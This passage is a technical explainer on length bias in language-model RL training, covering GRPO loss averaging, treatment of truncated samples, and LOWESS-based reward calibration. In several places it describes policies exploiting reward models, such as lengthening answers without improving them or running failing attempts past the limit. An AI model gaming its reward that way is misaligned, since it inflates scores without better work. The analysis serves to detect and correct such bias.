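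| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 31.7% | 32.9% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 44.8% | 43.6% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 46.1% | 43.5% | 46.4% |

At the end of training, averaging over all tokens gave lower accuracy than averaging per response in three of the four settings. It led in three of the four when each run was judged by its best checkpoint, but its accuracy then fell further by the end of training. Balanced aggregation came first in three settings, but by more than 0.3 points in only one. Differences this small could easily change if someone repeated the runs.

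Huang and colleagues attribute the pattern to answer length. Averaging per response gives the tokens of long answers little weight, so it should do badly when lengths vary a lot. Averaging over all tokens should do badly when wrong answers are much longer than correct ones. In their runs, lengths varied more for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the length gap between wrong and correct answers was larger for Qwen3-1.7B.

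Nohara and colleagues found further support for the first half of this explanation. When they trained the pretrained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with the per-response average, training was unstable, and wrong answers became much longer than correct ones. The standard deviation of that model's answer lengths for the same prompt was 1.10 times the mean length. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned to write long reasoning from DeepSeek's R1, the ratio was 0.45, and training was stable. A developer can measure this spread before training starts.

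### How large the effect is

*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that dividing by length has a "not very significant" effect in GRPO, because correct and wrong answers have roughly equal total influence on each update. Even on a hard problem where only one answer in eight is correct, that answer's advantage is 2.65 and each wrong answer's is −0.38, so the correct answer has as much influence as the seven wrong ones together. The loss still favors short answers among the correct ones and long answers among the wrong ones, but these effects pull the average length in opposite directions.

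The measured changes in length are sometimes small. In *R²PO* (2026), 100 steps of GRPO raised the average length of wrong answers from 281 to 295 tokens, while correct answers stayed at 212. The measurement used only 100 grade-school math problems. *AMIR-GRPO* (2026) adds a preference term to GRPO that penalizes long, low-reward answers more heavily, but wrong answers became only 1% shorter on one benchmark and 3% on another. These figures come from short answers and modest training, so they don't rule out the larger effect Liu and colleagues observed over a longer run.

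*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* finds that the effect is stronger in GSPO, a variant of GRPO. GSPO compares the current policy with the policy that generated the samples, using whole responses instead of individual tokens. It also clips whole responses, which removes many more tokens from the update.

GSPO also divides by length when it corrects for changes in the policy since sampling. The correction uses the ratio of a response's likelihood under the current policy to its likelihood under the policy that sampled it, and GSPO reduces this ratio to a per-token average. If each token has become 1% more probable, a 100-token response has become 2.7 times as probable and a 1,000-token response about 21,000 times as probable, but GSPO gives both a ratio of 1.01. *ReSPO* (2026) describes this as accepting bias to reduce variance, since the full ratios would be too extreme to train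 on. The strength of the correction then depends on length, although the reward still does not.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to RL training, recommends switching to the per-response average when answers lengthen without becoming more accurate. It says this fixes the bias that Dr. GRPO removes, but Dr. GRPO removes that bias by dropping the per-response average. The switch could still help in a run where wrong answers are much longer than correct ones, for the reason Huang and colleagues give.

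### The same average with a learned reward

The experiments by Liu, Huang and Nohara and their colleagues all rewarded checkable answers. When a reward model favors length instead, long answers tend to have positive advantages. In the running example, D's advantage is 36% larger than C's (0.96 versus 0.71), but after GRPO divides by length, D's weight per token is only 2% larger. In this case, dividing by each response's length slows the growth in answer length, and dividing by Dr. GRPO's constant instead would speed it up.

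Conversely, dividing by length shrinks the penalty on a long answer with a below-average score. The net effect in RLHF therefore depends on how the reward model scores long answers to the same prompt. A developer can test whether the reward or the loss is making answers longer by training on the same reward with both kinds of average. If answers lengthen under only one of them, the problem is in the loss, and a length penalty would adjust the reward to compensate for it.

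## What happens when overlong samples are discarded?

Every RL run has a maximum number of tokens per answer, and generation stops there even mid-sentence. The developer must then decide how to handle the truncated answer in training. The reward model or answer checker can score the text as it stands. Alternatively, the training code can assign it a fixed reward of zero or less, mask it so that its tokens are left out of the loss, or replace it with another sample. Some developers treat finished answers above a chosen length in the same ways.

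Masking and replacement both discard the answer. This removes a signal from training but doesn't punish length, as a GRPO group of four shows. Two answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, one is wrong and earns 0, and one hits the limit:

| Treatment of the truncated answer | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of the wrong answer | Advantage of the truncated answer |
|---|---|---|---|
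| Reward of 0 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Reward of −1 | +0.90 | −0.30 | −1.51 |
| Left out of the group | +0.71 | −1.41 | None |
| Reward of 0 counted in the group's mean and standard deviation, loss masked | +1.00 | −1.00 | None |

Suppose a group contains two correct answers with a reward of 1, one wrong answer with a reward of 0, and one truncated answer, and the update compares each reward with the group's average. Giving the truncated answer a reward of 0 discourages it as much as the wrong answer, and giving it −1 discourages it five times as much as the wrong answer. If the code discards the truncated answer, the update compares only the three finished answers, so the model isn't penalized for exceeding the length limit. If the correct answers are longer than the wrong one, the update may make future answers longer.

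Masking a truncated answer's loss but keeping its zero reward in the group's statistics is a compromise. The update doesn't act on the truncated answer directly, but the advantages of the finished answers now add up to +1 instead of zero, so the update pushes the model toward finishing.

### Learned reward models: replacing long answers

In the early RLHF version of this correction, Singhal and colleagues (2023) replaced answers above a length threshold with random samples from the same batch during PPO, so that no update would encourage the long ones. They set the threshold 24 tokens above the SFT model's approximate mean length, which made it 74 tokens on RLCD, 124 on WebGPT and 224 on Stack. They chose this margin to keep training stable, but PPO still failed to raise the reward on two of the three datasets.

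Replacing discarded samples with shorter answers keeps the batch at full size but counts some of those answers twice. In PPO, the replacement can come from a different prompt because the value function estimates the expected reward for each prompt separately, whereas in GRPO it would have to come from the same prompt.

With a length-biased reward model, discarding overlong answers removes the encouragement to write past the limit. In the running example, a limit of 300 tokens removes D and leaves A, B and C with advantages of −1.34, 0.27 and 1.07. The update no longer reinforces D, but it reinforces C more strongly because C's advantage rises from 0.71 to 1.07. Answers would therefore still tend to grow until they reached the limit.

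Scoring truncated text without discarding it doesn't stop the growth either. The ordinary WebGPT run had a training limit of 156 tokens. When the researchers later allowed 256 tokens, the trained policy averaged 230, so at least 70% of its answers must have exceeded 156. Late in training, the reward model was presumably scoring mostly unfinished answers, and the scores didn't lead the policy to stop sooner.

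Giving overlong answers a fixed reward of zero is risky with a learned reward model, because the model's zero point is arbitrary. Zero would have been an above-average score on WebGPT, where the SFT model's average was negative, but a severe penalty on RLCD. A developer could instead give overlong answers a reward just below the lowest score in their group.

### DAPO's filter and graded penalty

The experiments from 2025 and 2026 described below all use verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer. A truncated answer has usually not reached its final result, so it gets the same reward as a wrong one. Discarding truncated answers therefore removes a signal that discourages overlong answers, the opposite of what happens with a reward model that favors length.

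*DAPO* argues that this discouragement is partly noise, because it penalizes sound reasoning for exceeding the length limit. Suppose the truncated answer in the group of four would have been correct with a few hundred more tokens. It would then have earned a reward of 1 and an advantage of +0.58. Because it was cut off, every token instead gets an advantage of −1, including those in the correct steps.

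*DAPO* first masks the loss of truncated answers, which it calls overlong filtering. It also applies the threshold rule described earlier, with a penalty that grows from 0 at 16,384 tokens to −1 at the generation limit of 20,480. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so a correct answer that just fits still totals 0, more than any wrong answer. This trains the policy toward shorter correct answers in this range without training it toward wrong ones.

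The developers trained Qwen2.5-32B, a base model, on math problems and tested each version on AIME 2024. Each row adds one change to those above it:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30% |
| Masking truncated answers | 36% |
| Looser clipping of probability increases | 38% |
| Graded length penalty | 41% |
| Equal weight per token in the loss | 42% |
| Resampling prompts whose answers are all correct or all wrong | 50% |

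The filter added six points and the graded penalty three, but these gains depend on the order in which the changes were added. The filter came first, when accuracy was lowest and had the most room to improve. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so six points amount to about two problems. Averaging over 32 attempts at each problem reduces the noise from sampling answers but not the variation between training runs.

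If the developers kept the filter on when they added the penalty, the penalty could affect only answers that finished within the last 4,096 tokens before the length limit. It would then lower the reward as answers approached the limit, while answers that went past the limit would have no direct effect on the loss.

### Whether masking helps depends on the limit

In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared masking overlong answers with giving them a negative reward while training a 7-billion-parameter model on math with GRPO. Masking clearly helped when the length limit was 8,000 or 16,000 tokens. The advantage shrank at 24,000, and at 32,000 masking could lower accuracy. They conclude that overlong answers should be penalized later in training, after the limit has risen.

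*Part I*, the comparison of RL techniques for reasoning, also found that masking overlong samples had a substantial benefit with a limit of 8,000 tokens, but limited benefit on tasks that need very long reasoning. It reports that with a high limit, the mask mostly removes unproductive answers. Truncated answers from instruction-tuned models increasingly consisted of endless repetition.

The benefit of masking may fade at longer limits because the mix of truncated answers changes. At 8,000 tokens, many may be sound reasoning that was cut off. At 32,000, a larger share are probably stuck in a loop, and a negative reward trains the policy to avoid loops, while a mask doesn't.

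Developers also differ in practice. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1*, a set of notes on an open family of reasoning models, lists leaving truncated answers unmasked as a refinement to GRPO, even though training started with a short length limit that was later raised.

### How a policy can drift past the limit

In PPO, the developer must also decide whether the value function should learn from truncated answers. If it doesn't, it learns to predict V, the average reward of finished answers only. Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, show what happens when this prediction is accurate and the policy update leaves out truncated answers as well. For a given prompt, and ignoring PPO's clipping and the KL penalty, the expected update is

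average over finished answers of (R − V) · ∇ log π(y | x) = ∇ E[R | finished]

where R is an answer's reward and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. Training then maximizes the average reward of the answers that finish, however few of them there are. Suppose a policy finishes 90% of its answers, and these have an average reward of 0.5. If it changes so that only 10% finish, with an average reward of 0.8, the masked objective rises from 0.5 to 0.8. With truncated answers counted as zero, the overall average falls from 0.45 to 0.08. One way to improve the masked objective is to let attempts that would have failed run past the limit.

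If the value function learns from all answers, the masked policy update gains a second term:

(average reward of finished answers − average reward of all answers) · ∇ log P(finished)

This term makes finishing more likely whenever finished answers score better on average. In the GRPO group of four, the corresponding difference is 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6, so keeping the zero in the group's mean favors finishing. Masking the policy update still distorts it, but Zhou and colleagues show that the distortion is at most proportional to the probability of truncation, so it is small when few answers hit the limit.

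They tested three options on a 9-billion-parameter model, using 200 programming problems with graded scores and a limit of 32,768 tokens:

| Masking | Result |
|---|---|
| None | The reward collapsed repeatedly |
| Policy and value function | Finished answers scored better, but nearly all answers eventually hit the limit, and overall reward stayed low |
| Policy only | Highest overall reward, with a spike in truncation and a drop in reward near step 160 |

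Masking only the policy update did not reliably keep training stable. Two of three runs with different initializations of the value function collapsed.

In math training with a limit of 8,192 tokens, masking both updates again increased truncation and lowered accuracy. The run that masked only the policy update performed about as well as the unmasked run at first, then collapsed. Its best accuracy on AIME 2024 was 60.7%, compared with 64.1% without masking.

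That result conflicts with the benefit other researchers found at about 8,000 tokens. Their experiments used different models, and AceReason was trained with GRPO instead of PPO, so a short limit alone doesn't guarantee that masking will help. Zhou and colleagues reached 65.5% by combining policy-only masking with two changes to how the value function learns. One gives less weight to prompts whose rewards vary widely, and the other splits each batch into smaller updates to limit the influence of outliers.

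### Truncation as the length penalty

Masking overlong samples removes a penalty on long answers that is useful when the aim is to shorten them. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) used truncation as their only length penalty, giving zero reward to any answer over 4,000 tokens. They trained 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek-R1 that already wrote long reasoning.

With ordinary GRPO, the 7-billion-parameter model's answers became shorter, but its accuracy on AIME 2024 kept falling. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to the optimization method rather than the penalty. Lowering the limit from 16,000 to 4,000 tokens raised the average variance of advantages at the start of training from 0.29 to 0.40, which they argue makes GRPO's estimates less reliable.

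Their recipe, called DLER, makes three changes to GRPO. It divides advantages by the standard deviation of the whole batch, not of each group, which stopped the decline and made accuracy about 3% higher at a similar length. It also loosens the clipping of probability increases. The tighter limit had mostly clipped uncommon words that begin a new line of reasoning, such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". Finally, it resamples prompts whose 16 answers all earn the same reward. The full recipe gave these results, with lengths averaged over five math benchmarks:

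| Starting model | Length before | Length after | AIME 2024 before | AIME 2024 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 1.5 billion parameters | 10,499 | 2,466 | 29.8% | 34.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7 billion parameters | 7,747 | 2,405 | 55.4% | 55.6% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano, 8 billion parameters | 5,996 | 2,735 | 66.4% | 63.5% |

The tests allowed up to 32,000 tokens, so the models had learned to write less even when the training limit did not apply. The Nemotron run, which had a limit of 6,000 tokens, lost accuracy on AIME and slightly on MATH but gained a little on the other three benchmarks. Liu and colleagues attribute the losses to public training problems that were too limited for a model this strong. They recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy by adding only the largest weight changes to the original model, though this made answers somewhat longer.

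More elaborate length penalties, trained with the same recipe, gave different trade-offs between length and accuracy but no clear improvement over truncation. Training with truncation also takes less compute, because generation stops at 4,000 tokens, while with the other penalties the whole answer must be generated before its length can be measured.

These results don't contradict the case for masking. *DAPO* started from a base model that had yet to learn long reasoning and used its length limit mainly to keep generation manageable, whereas DLER's limit was the target length for models that started out writing far more than they needed to.

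### Fewer updates from hard prompts

A length limit affects hard prompts most, because they tend to need longer answers. Suppose 95% of answers to an easy prompt finish, but only 20% of answers to a hard one do. With 16 samples each, masking the unfinished answers leaves about 15 for the easy prompt and 3 for the hard one. Those three are the shortest attempts, which may not include the approach required to solve the problem. If all 16 hit the limit, the hard prompt contributes nothing to training.

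A reward of zero doesn't solve the last problem, because when all 16 answers to a prompt get the same reward, their advantages are all zero. Early in the DLER experiments, nearly half of the prompts had no rewarded answer, mostly because every answer was too long. Liu and colleagues argue that this skewed training toward prompts that the model could already solve briefly. Later, all 16 answers were correct for nearly 40% of prompts. Without resampling, answers settled at about 2,000 tokens, half the limit. Liu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on easy prompts.

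Those all-correct prompts also had zero advantages, so they can't have shortened answers directly. More likely, few prompts with mixed results remained, and these had too much influence on the update. When resampling filled the batch with mixed prompts, answers shortened quickly, then grew again toward the limit as harder prompts began to contribute.

Resampling still skips a hard prompt until the policy can solve it at least once within the token limit. Raising the limit in stages, as AceReason did from 8,000 to 24,000 tokens, lets the policy use more tokens on such prompts later in training.

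## How does post-hoc calibration estimate and subtract the length effect?

Huang and colleagues' post-hoc calibration method takes each answer's reward and subtracts the average reward for answers of about the same length. An answer therefore scores well if its reward is above that average.

### Splitting the reward into two parts

In symbols, the split of the reward into quality and length bias is

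r(x, y) = r*(x, y) + b(len(y))

Here r* is the calibrated reward, meaning the score without the length effect, and b is a bias that depends only on length. The difference in reward between two answers is then

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = [r*(x, y₁) − r*(x, y₂)] + [b(len(y₁)) − b(len(y₂))]

Calibration estimates the second bracket and subtracts it. A constant added to b at every length would cancel out, so the method only has to estimate how b differs between lengths.

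Separating r into these two parts requires assumptions. The most important is that longer answers are, on average, neither better nor worse than shorter ones. For any two lengths l₁ and l₂,

E[r*(x, y₁) − r*(x, y₂) | len(y₁) = l₁, len(y₂) = l₂] = 0

The two answers in a pair can still differ greatly in quality, as long as these differences average to zero across pairs. Any systematic difference in reward between long and short answers must then be bias.

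The method also needs enough scored answers near every length, which Huang and colleagues call sufficient density. Finally, the bias must change slowly with length. In symbols, there is a constant K such that

|b(l₁) − b(l₂)| ≤ K · |l₁ − l₂|

With K = 0.001, for example, the biases of two answers 50 tokens apart can differ by at most 0.05. Answers of 180 and 220 tokens can therefore help estimate the bias at 200.

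### From a local average to a local line

The simplest estimate of the bias at length l is the average reward of all answers whose length is within a distance d of l. The average mixes lengths with different biases if d is too large, and partly reflects the quality of a few particular answers if d is too small. Huang and colleagues chose d by intuition, based on the average difference in length between the two answers in a pair, though versions of the paper differ on whether d is all of that average or a quarter of it. They leave a pair uncorrected when fewer than 10 scored answers are close enough in length.

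No single distance suits every length, because a range of 50 tokens either way may cover thousands of answers around 200 tokens long but only a handful around 2,000.

Local averages are also inaccurate at the ends of the length range. Suppose that no answer is shorter than 100 tokens, rewards rise by 0.0035 per token, and d is 50. The answers within d of 100 tokens then run from 100 to 150 tokens and average about 125, so the estimated reward at 100 tokens is about 0.09 too high. A straight line fitted to the same answers avoids this error because it accounts for the slope when used to estimate the reward at 100 tokens.

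Locally weighted regression addresses both problems. For each estimate, it uses a fixed share of the dataset, the answers closest in length, instead of all answers within a fixed distance, so the range of lengths widens where answers are scarce. It also fits a line to the rewards of those answers instead of averaging them.

### LOWESS step by step

Huang and colleagues use a robust form of this regression called LOWESS (locally weighted scatterplot smoothing), which W. S. Cleveland published in 1979. For n scored answers, it works as follows:

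1. Take an answer of length l and find the f · n answers closest to it in length. The bandwidth f is a share between 0 and 1. Let h be the distance to the farthest of these neighbors.
2. Give each neighbor j the "tricube" weight (1 − (|len_j − l| / h)³)³.
3. Fit a straight line to the neighbors' rewards by weighted least squares. The line's value at l is the fitted reward, r̂(l).
4. Repeat this for every answer, then compute the absolute residuals |r − r̂| and their median, s.
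5. Multiply each answer's weight by (1 − (|r − r̂| / 6s)²)², or by zero if its residual exceeds 6s, and fit the lines again. Do this three times.
6. Subtract the final fitted reward from each answer's score. The residual, r(x, y) − r̂(len(y)), is the new reward.

The tricube function gives the most weight to the answers closest in length. If h is 200 tokens, an answer of the same length has a weight of 1, while a difference of 100 tokens lowers the weight to 0.67 and a difference of 180 tokens lowers it to 0.02.

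Step 5 limits the influence of outliers, such as a garbled answer with an extremely low score. An answer whose residual is three times the median keeps 56% of its weight. The reduced weight affects only the shape of the curve, and the outlier's own score receives the same correction as any other answer of its length. According to the documentation of statsmodels, the Python library that Huang and colleagues used, these extra rounds of fitting help most when the noise contains very extreme values. Each round takes about as long as the original fit.

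Huang and colleagues chose the bandwidth according to the amount of data:

| Use | Scored answers | Bandwidth f | Answers in each local fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing reward models on RewardBench | 5,970 | 0.9 | About 5,400 |
| Ranking language models on AlpacaEval | About 150,000 | 1/3 | About 50,000 |
| Choosing DPO pairs | About 300,000 | 1/3 | About 100,000 |

RewardBench has few answers at some lengths, so the local fits there draw on most of the dataset. A larger bandwidth gives a smoother curve but can miss a bend in the relationship between length and reward. Each use of the calibration applied the same settings to every reward model. Huang and colleagues describe 1/3 as the library's default bandwidth, but the documentation gives 2/3, so anyone repeating the calibration should set it explicitly.

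The fitted reward depends only on length, so answers of the same length can share one regression. The library can also fit lines only at spaced-out lengths and interpolate between them, which saves more time on large datasets.

The same procedure works for other features that a program can count. Huang and colleagues also applied it to formatting, measured by the number of headers, lists and bold phrases in an answer. To correct for length and formatting together, they put both on the same scale and define the nearest neighbors by the combined distance. They caution that this treats the two features as equally important and ignores any correlation between them.

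### Calibrating the running example

Suppose that a LOWESS curve fitted to answers from many prompts gives average rewards of 0.40, 0.75, 0.90 and 1.05 at the lengths of A, B, C and D. The table compares this curve with a single straight line fitted to the same four averages:

| Answer | Length (tokens) | Reward | LOWESS curve | Reward minus curve | Single line | Reward minus line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
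| A | 100 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| B | 200 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| C | 300 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| D | 400 | 1.00 | 1.05 | −0.05 | 1.09 | −0.09 |

After LOWESS calibration, A ranks first because it scores 0.10 more than a typical 100-token answer, while D scores 0.05 less than a typical 400-token answer. In GRPO, the advantages become 1.15 for A, 0.23 for B and C, and −1.61 for D, so training would discourage D, the answer it previously encouraged most.

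The curve must be fitted to answers from many prompts. A flexible curve fitted to these four answers alone could pass through all of them, leaving four residuals of zero and no training signal.

Subtracting the single line makes B the winner. The line has a slope of 0.0021 per token, so subtracting it is equivalent to a length penalty with α = 0.0021, estimated from the scores instead of chosen by the developer. But the line corrects too little between 100 and 200 tokens, where the curve rises by 0.0035 per token, and too much after that, where the curve rises by only 0.0015 per token.

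During training, a policy can exploit the bias that remains. After subtracting the line, a typical 100-token answer scores −0.06 and a typical 200-token answer scores 0.08. A policy could therefore gain 0.14 by lengthening its answers from 100 to 200 tokens without improving them, even though the correlation between the leftover scores and length is zero. LOWESS would give both typical answers a score of zero.

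Huang and colleagues also tested subtracting a fixed length penalty before applying LOWESS. In theory, the penalty makes no difference, because subtracting a straight line from the data subtracts the same line from every local fit and leaves the residuals unchanged. The paper reports different results with and without the penalty, so its code may not have followed this description exactly.

### The calibration constant γ

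A developer may want to remove only part of the estimated length effect, or more than all of it. Huang and colleagues provide for this with a calibration constant γ:

calibrated difference = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − γ · [r̂(len(y₁)) − r̂(len(y₂))]

At γ = 0 the scores don't change, and at γ = 1 the method subtracts the whole estimated length effect. With γ above 1, the scores favor shorter answers than they do at γ = 1. In the running example, D scores highest when γ is below 1/3, C between 1/3 and 0.9, and A above 0.9.

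Unlike α, γ does not depend on the scale of the reward. Multiplying every score by ten also multiplies the fitted curve by ten, so the same answer still scores highest at each value of γ. Adding a constant to every score raises the curve by that constant and leaves the residuals unchanged.

γ is there because quality may depend on length. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption can fail for a particular subset of instructions, such as prompts that all end with a request to be as concise as possible. Shorter answers follow that request better, so true quality should be negatively correlated with length. They write "positively correlated", which appears to be a slip. Prompts that ask for detailed essays would have a positive correlation.

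In either case, the fitted curve includes the average effect of length on quality as well as the bias. Suppose that the bias adds 0.0020 per token for every kind of prompt:

| Prompts used to fit the curve | Bias per token | Change in quality per token | Slope of the fitted curve | γ that removes only the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General mix | 0.0020 | 0 | 0.0020 | 1 |
| Requests for concise answers | 0.0020 | −0.0005 | 0.0015 | 1.33 |
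| Requests for detailed answers | 0.0020 | +0.0005 | 0.0025 | 0.8 |

Setting γ = 1 would remove the reward's overall preference for short answers on prompts that call for concise answers, and its justified preference for long answers on prompts that call for detailed ones. Setting γ = 1.33 would keep the preference for short answers on the concise-answer prompts.

A developer needs evidence besides the scores, such as human comparisons or knowledge of the task, to find the right value of γ. Huang and colleagues expected the best γ to exceed 1 on RewardBench, where the shorter answer is correct more often than not, and it did.

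Adjusting γ can't correct every error, because it only scales the fitted curve. For example, if quality in the concise-answer set fell by 0.0020 per token, this drop would exactly cancel the length bias. The fitted curve would then be flat, and calibration would subtract nothing at any value of γ.

In that case, it is better to fit the curve on a general mix of prompts and then apply it to the prompts that ask for short answers. If length and quality are unrelated in the mix, the curve captures only the length bias, so subtracting it preserves the preference for short answers on those prompts. This works only if the reward model has the same length bias on both sets of prompts.

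### One curve for many prompts

That condition can fail, as it did for the Skywork reward models that favored longer answers to everyday instructions but shorter ones to math problems. A curve fitted to both kinds of prompt would average the two effects and could make the bias worse on one of them.

*Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (2025) makes a related criticism of earlier length corrections. It argues that the length people prefer varies with the query, and that ignoring this legitimate influence has made reward models less accurate. It instead adjusts the role of length in the reward according to the prompt, whereas γ is the same for all prompts.

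The arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores can also cause errors, because the independence assumption concerns two answers to the same prompt, but LOWESS averages rewards across prompts. Suppose that essay prompts have answers of around 400 tokens and scores of around 3, that trivia prompts have answers of around 100 tokens and scores of around 1, and that length has no effect on the score within each prompt. The fitted curve would still rise by about 2 points over 300 tokens, so calibration would give a 300-token essay an unearned advantage of about 0.67 over a 400-token one.

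The size of this error in practice is unclear, but Fein and colleagues found a large gap between pooled and within-prompt correlations, which suggests the error may be substantial.

One remedy is to regress the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt on their difference in length, because the prompt's constant cancels. Huang and colleagues used this version for GPT-4 as a judge because GPT-4 compares two answers and gives a probability p of preferring one, not a separate score for each. They converted p to a reward difference with the inverse of the Bradley–Terry formula, log(p / (1 − p)), and applied the regression to that. The drawback is that the estimate depends only on the difference in length, so 100 extra tokens have the same estimated effect on a short answer as on a long one.

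The choice of answers for fitting the curve also matters when the calibrated scores are used for training. Huang and colleagues trained with DPO, where the reward model scores all the answers before training begins, so the developer can fit a single curve to all of them. In PPO or GRPO, the policy keeps writing new answers during training, and these may reach lengths that were rare when the developer fitted the curve.

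Refitting the curve during training would solve that problem but could also subtract real improvement from the scores. This would happen if the data combined early, short answers with later ones that were both longer and better, because the estimated length effect would then include some of the improvement.

### ArmoRM's verbosity correction

ArmoRM, an open reward model introduced in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), uses a related correction. It predicts 19 ratings of an answer, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small gating network uses the prompt to assign each rating a nonnegative weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The final reward is the weighted sum of the ratings.

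Most of the ratings turned out to be highly correlated with verbosity. If every rating tends to rise with verbosity, a weighted sum without negative weights will too, so the gating network can't cancel the bias by itself. Wang and colleagues therefore adjust each rating rᵢ before combining them:

rᵢ′ = rᵢ − λᵢ · r_verbose

They choose each λᵢ so that the adjusted rating has zero correlation with the verbosity score on a reference dataset. With the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, the solution is

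λᵢ = (correlation of rᵢ and r_verbose) · (standard deviation of rᵢ) / (standard deviation of r_verbose)

If helpfulness and verbosity have a correlation of 0.6 and standard deviations of 0.20 and 0.25 respectively, then λ is 0.48, and an answer that scores 0.25 higher on verbosity loses 0.12 more from its helpfulness rating. This is equivalent to fitting a straight line and subtracting it, so a curved relationship can remain even when the correlation is zero.

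Wang and colleagues actually used the Spearman correlation, which compares ranks. It has no such formula for λ, so they would have had to search for each value numerically. Even if each adjusted rating has zero rank correlation with verbosity, the weighted sum of the ratings can still be correlated with it, especially when the weights change from prompt to prompt.

The correction uses a predicted verbosity rating instead of a token count. The model learned to predict this rating from HelpSteer, a dataset in which human annotators scored answers on several qualities. In principle, such a rating could distinguish a long answer that the prompt requires from a wordy one, which a token count can't do. But the correction misses any padding that the model doesn't rate as verbose.

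Unlike LOWESS calibration, this method requires a reward model that already has a verbosity output. The adjustment is also part of building the model, because it happens before the gating network learns its weights from preference pairs. Wang and colleagues set the λ values on UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers rated by GPT-4, so the adjusted ratings may again correlate with verbosity on prompts or answers unlike those in the dataset.

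## How well does post-hoc calibration work?

In tests by Huang and colleagues, post-hoc calibration removed nearly all the correlation between reward and length. DPO on the calibrated scores also produced better policies than DPO on the original scores, and it beat a fixed length penalty by a smaller margin. In all these tests, the answers existed before the researchers fitted the curve, which is not the case in an RL run.

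### Accuracy on RewardBench

RewardBench averages a reward model's accuracy over four subsets of answer pairs, called Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning. Across 33 reward models, LOWESS calibration raised this score by 2.93 points on average and by 9.0 points at most. Five models lost accuracy, the worst by about one point. Subtracting the fixed penalty of 0.001 per character before calibrating raised the average gain to 3.11 points.

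Fitting a curve reduced the average absolute rank correlation between reward and length from 0.293 to 0.023, and the simpler method of subtracting a local average reduced it to 0.039. Huang and colleagues fitted each curve to the same answers on which they measured the correlation, so a near-zero result was almost guaranteed. It shows that the curve fits the data, but not that the length effect it removed was bias. The rise in accuracy is better evidence of that, because the fit uses only scores and lengths, not the labels that mark the better answer.

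However, the test set itself favors the correction. Always choosing the shorter answer is right 60% of the time on RewardBench as a whole and 90% of the time on Chat Hard. Chat Hard is one of four equally weighted subsets, so a gain of 12 points there alone would raise the overall score by 3. Reward models with a stronger preference for length also gained more from calibration, with a rank correlation of 0.76 on Chat Hard and 0.47 on the whole benchmark.

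Varying the calibration constant γ gives a rough idea of how much the test set matters:

| γ | Average gain | Largest loss for any model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.31 | 0.85 |
| 1.0 | 2.93 | 1.03 |
| 1.4 | 3.14 | 3.08 |
| 1.5 | 3.09 | 3.47 |

The average was highest at γ = 1.4, where the scores favor shorter answers. But raising γ from 1 to 1.4 added only 0.21 points, so most of the gain came from removing a preference for long answers. Removing that preference helps more on a test where the shorter answer is usually correct, and could lower accuracy where the longer one usually is.

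The method is not very sensitive to its other settings. Bandwidths from 0.1 to 1 gave average gains between 2.7 and 3.0 points, and larger bandwidths reduced the worst loss from 2.5 points to 1.0. Calibration still helped when Huang and colleagues fitted the curve to only a few hundred answers. It reversed more pairs for models with a stronger preference for long or short answers (a rank correlation of 0.84).

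The gains were smaller for the 46 models trained with DPO. LOWESS raised their accuracy by 1.6 points on average. The local average was less reliable, and lowered the accuracy of one model, Qwen1.5-72B-Chat, from 71.5% to 49.9%, about chance.

### Ranking language models on AlpacaEval

The second test, the ranking of language models, used eight reward models with a clear length bias. Huang and colleagues first measured how far an instruction to be brief or detailed could change the results. Five language models answered the prompts normally, concisely and in as much detail as possible. The measure, called gameability, is the normalized variance of a model's three win rates, averaged over the five models. Lower is better:

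| Reward model | Uncorrected | Fixed penalty | LOWESS | Fixed penalty, then LOWESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| internlm2-7b-reward | 21.2% | 13.6% | 9.0% | 25.6% |
| GRM-llama3-8B-sftreg | 31.7% | 23.4% | 10.0% | 14.8% |
| Eurus-RM-7b | 37.8% | 37.8% | 11.8% | 11.8% |
| Average of all eight | 30.2% | 21.0% | 10.1% | 18.1% |

LOWESS brought the average down to about the level of GPT-4's length-controlled win rates, which scored 11.0%. GPT-4's ordinary win rates scored 27.9%.

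Adding the fixed penalty undid much of this improvement. For internlm2-7b-reward, the combination was worse than no correction. LOWESS should have canceled the penalty, but the results suggest that some of it remained and biased the scores toward short answers. This would also explain why the combination did not harm Eurus-RM-7b, whose scores are on such a large scale that the fixed penalty alone has no visible effect. The combination is therefore a poor default, even though it gave the best average on RewardBench.

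Agreement with other rankings improved too, but by very different amounts. The table gives rank correlations averaged over the eight reward models:

| Reference ranking | Uncorrected | LOWESS |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (GPT-4, length-controlled) | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Chatbot Arena, February | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Chatbot Arena, August | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Chatbot Arena, August, adjusted for length | 0.85 | 0.92 |

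The August ranking covers more language models than the February one. On the unadjusted August ranking, calibration hardly helped on average and made two of the eight reward models worse. One explanation is that Arena users favor longer answers, so a reward model that ignores length predicts their votes less accurately. The larger gain on the adjusted August ranking fits this explanation, but the large gain on the unadjusted February ranking does not.

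### DPO on calibrated scores

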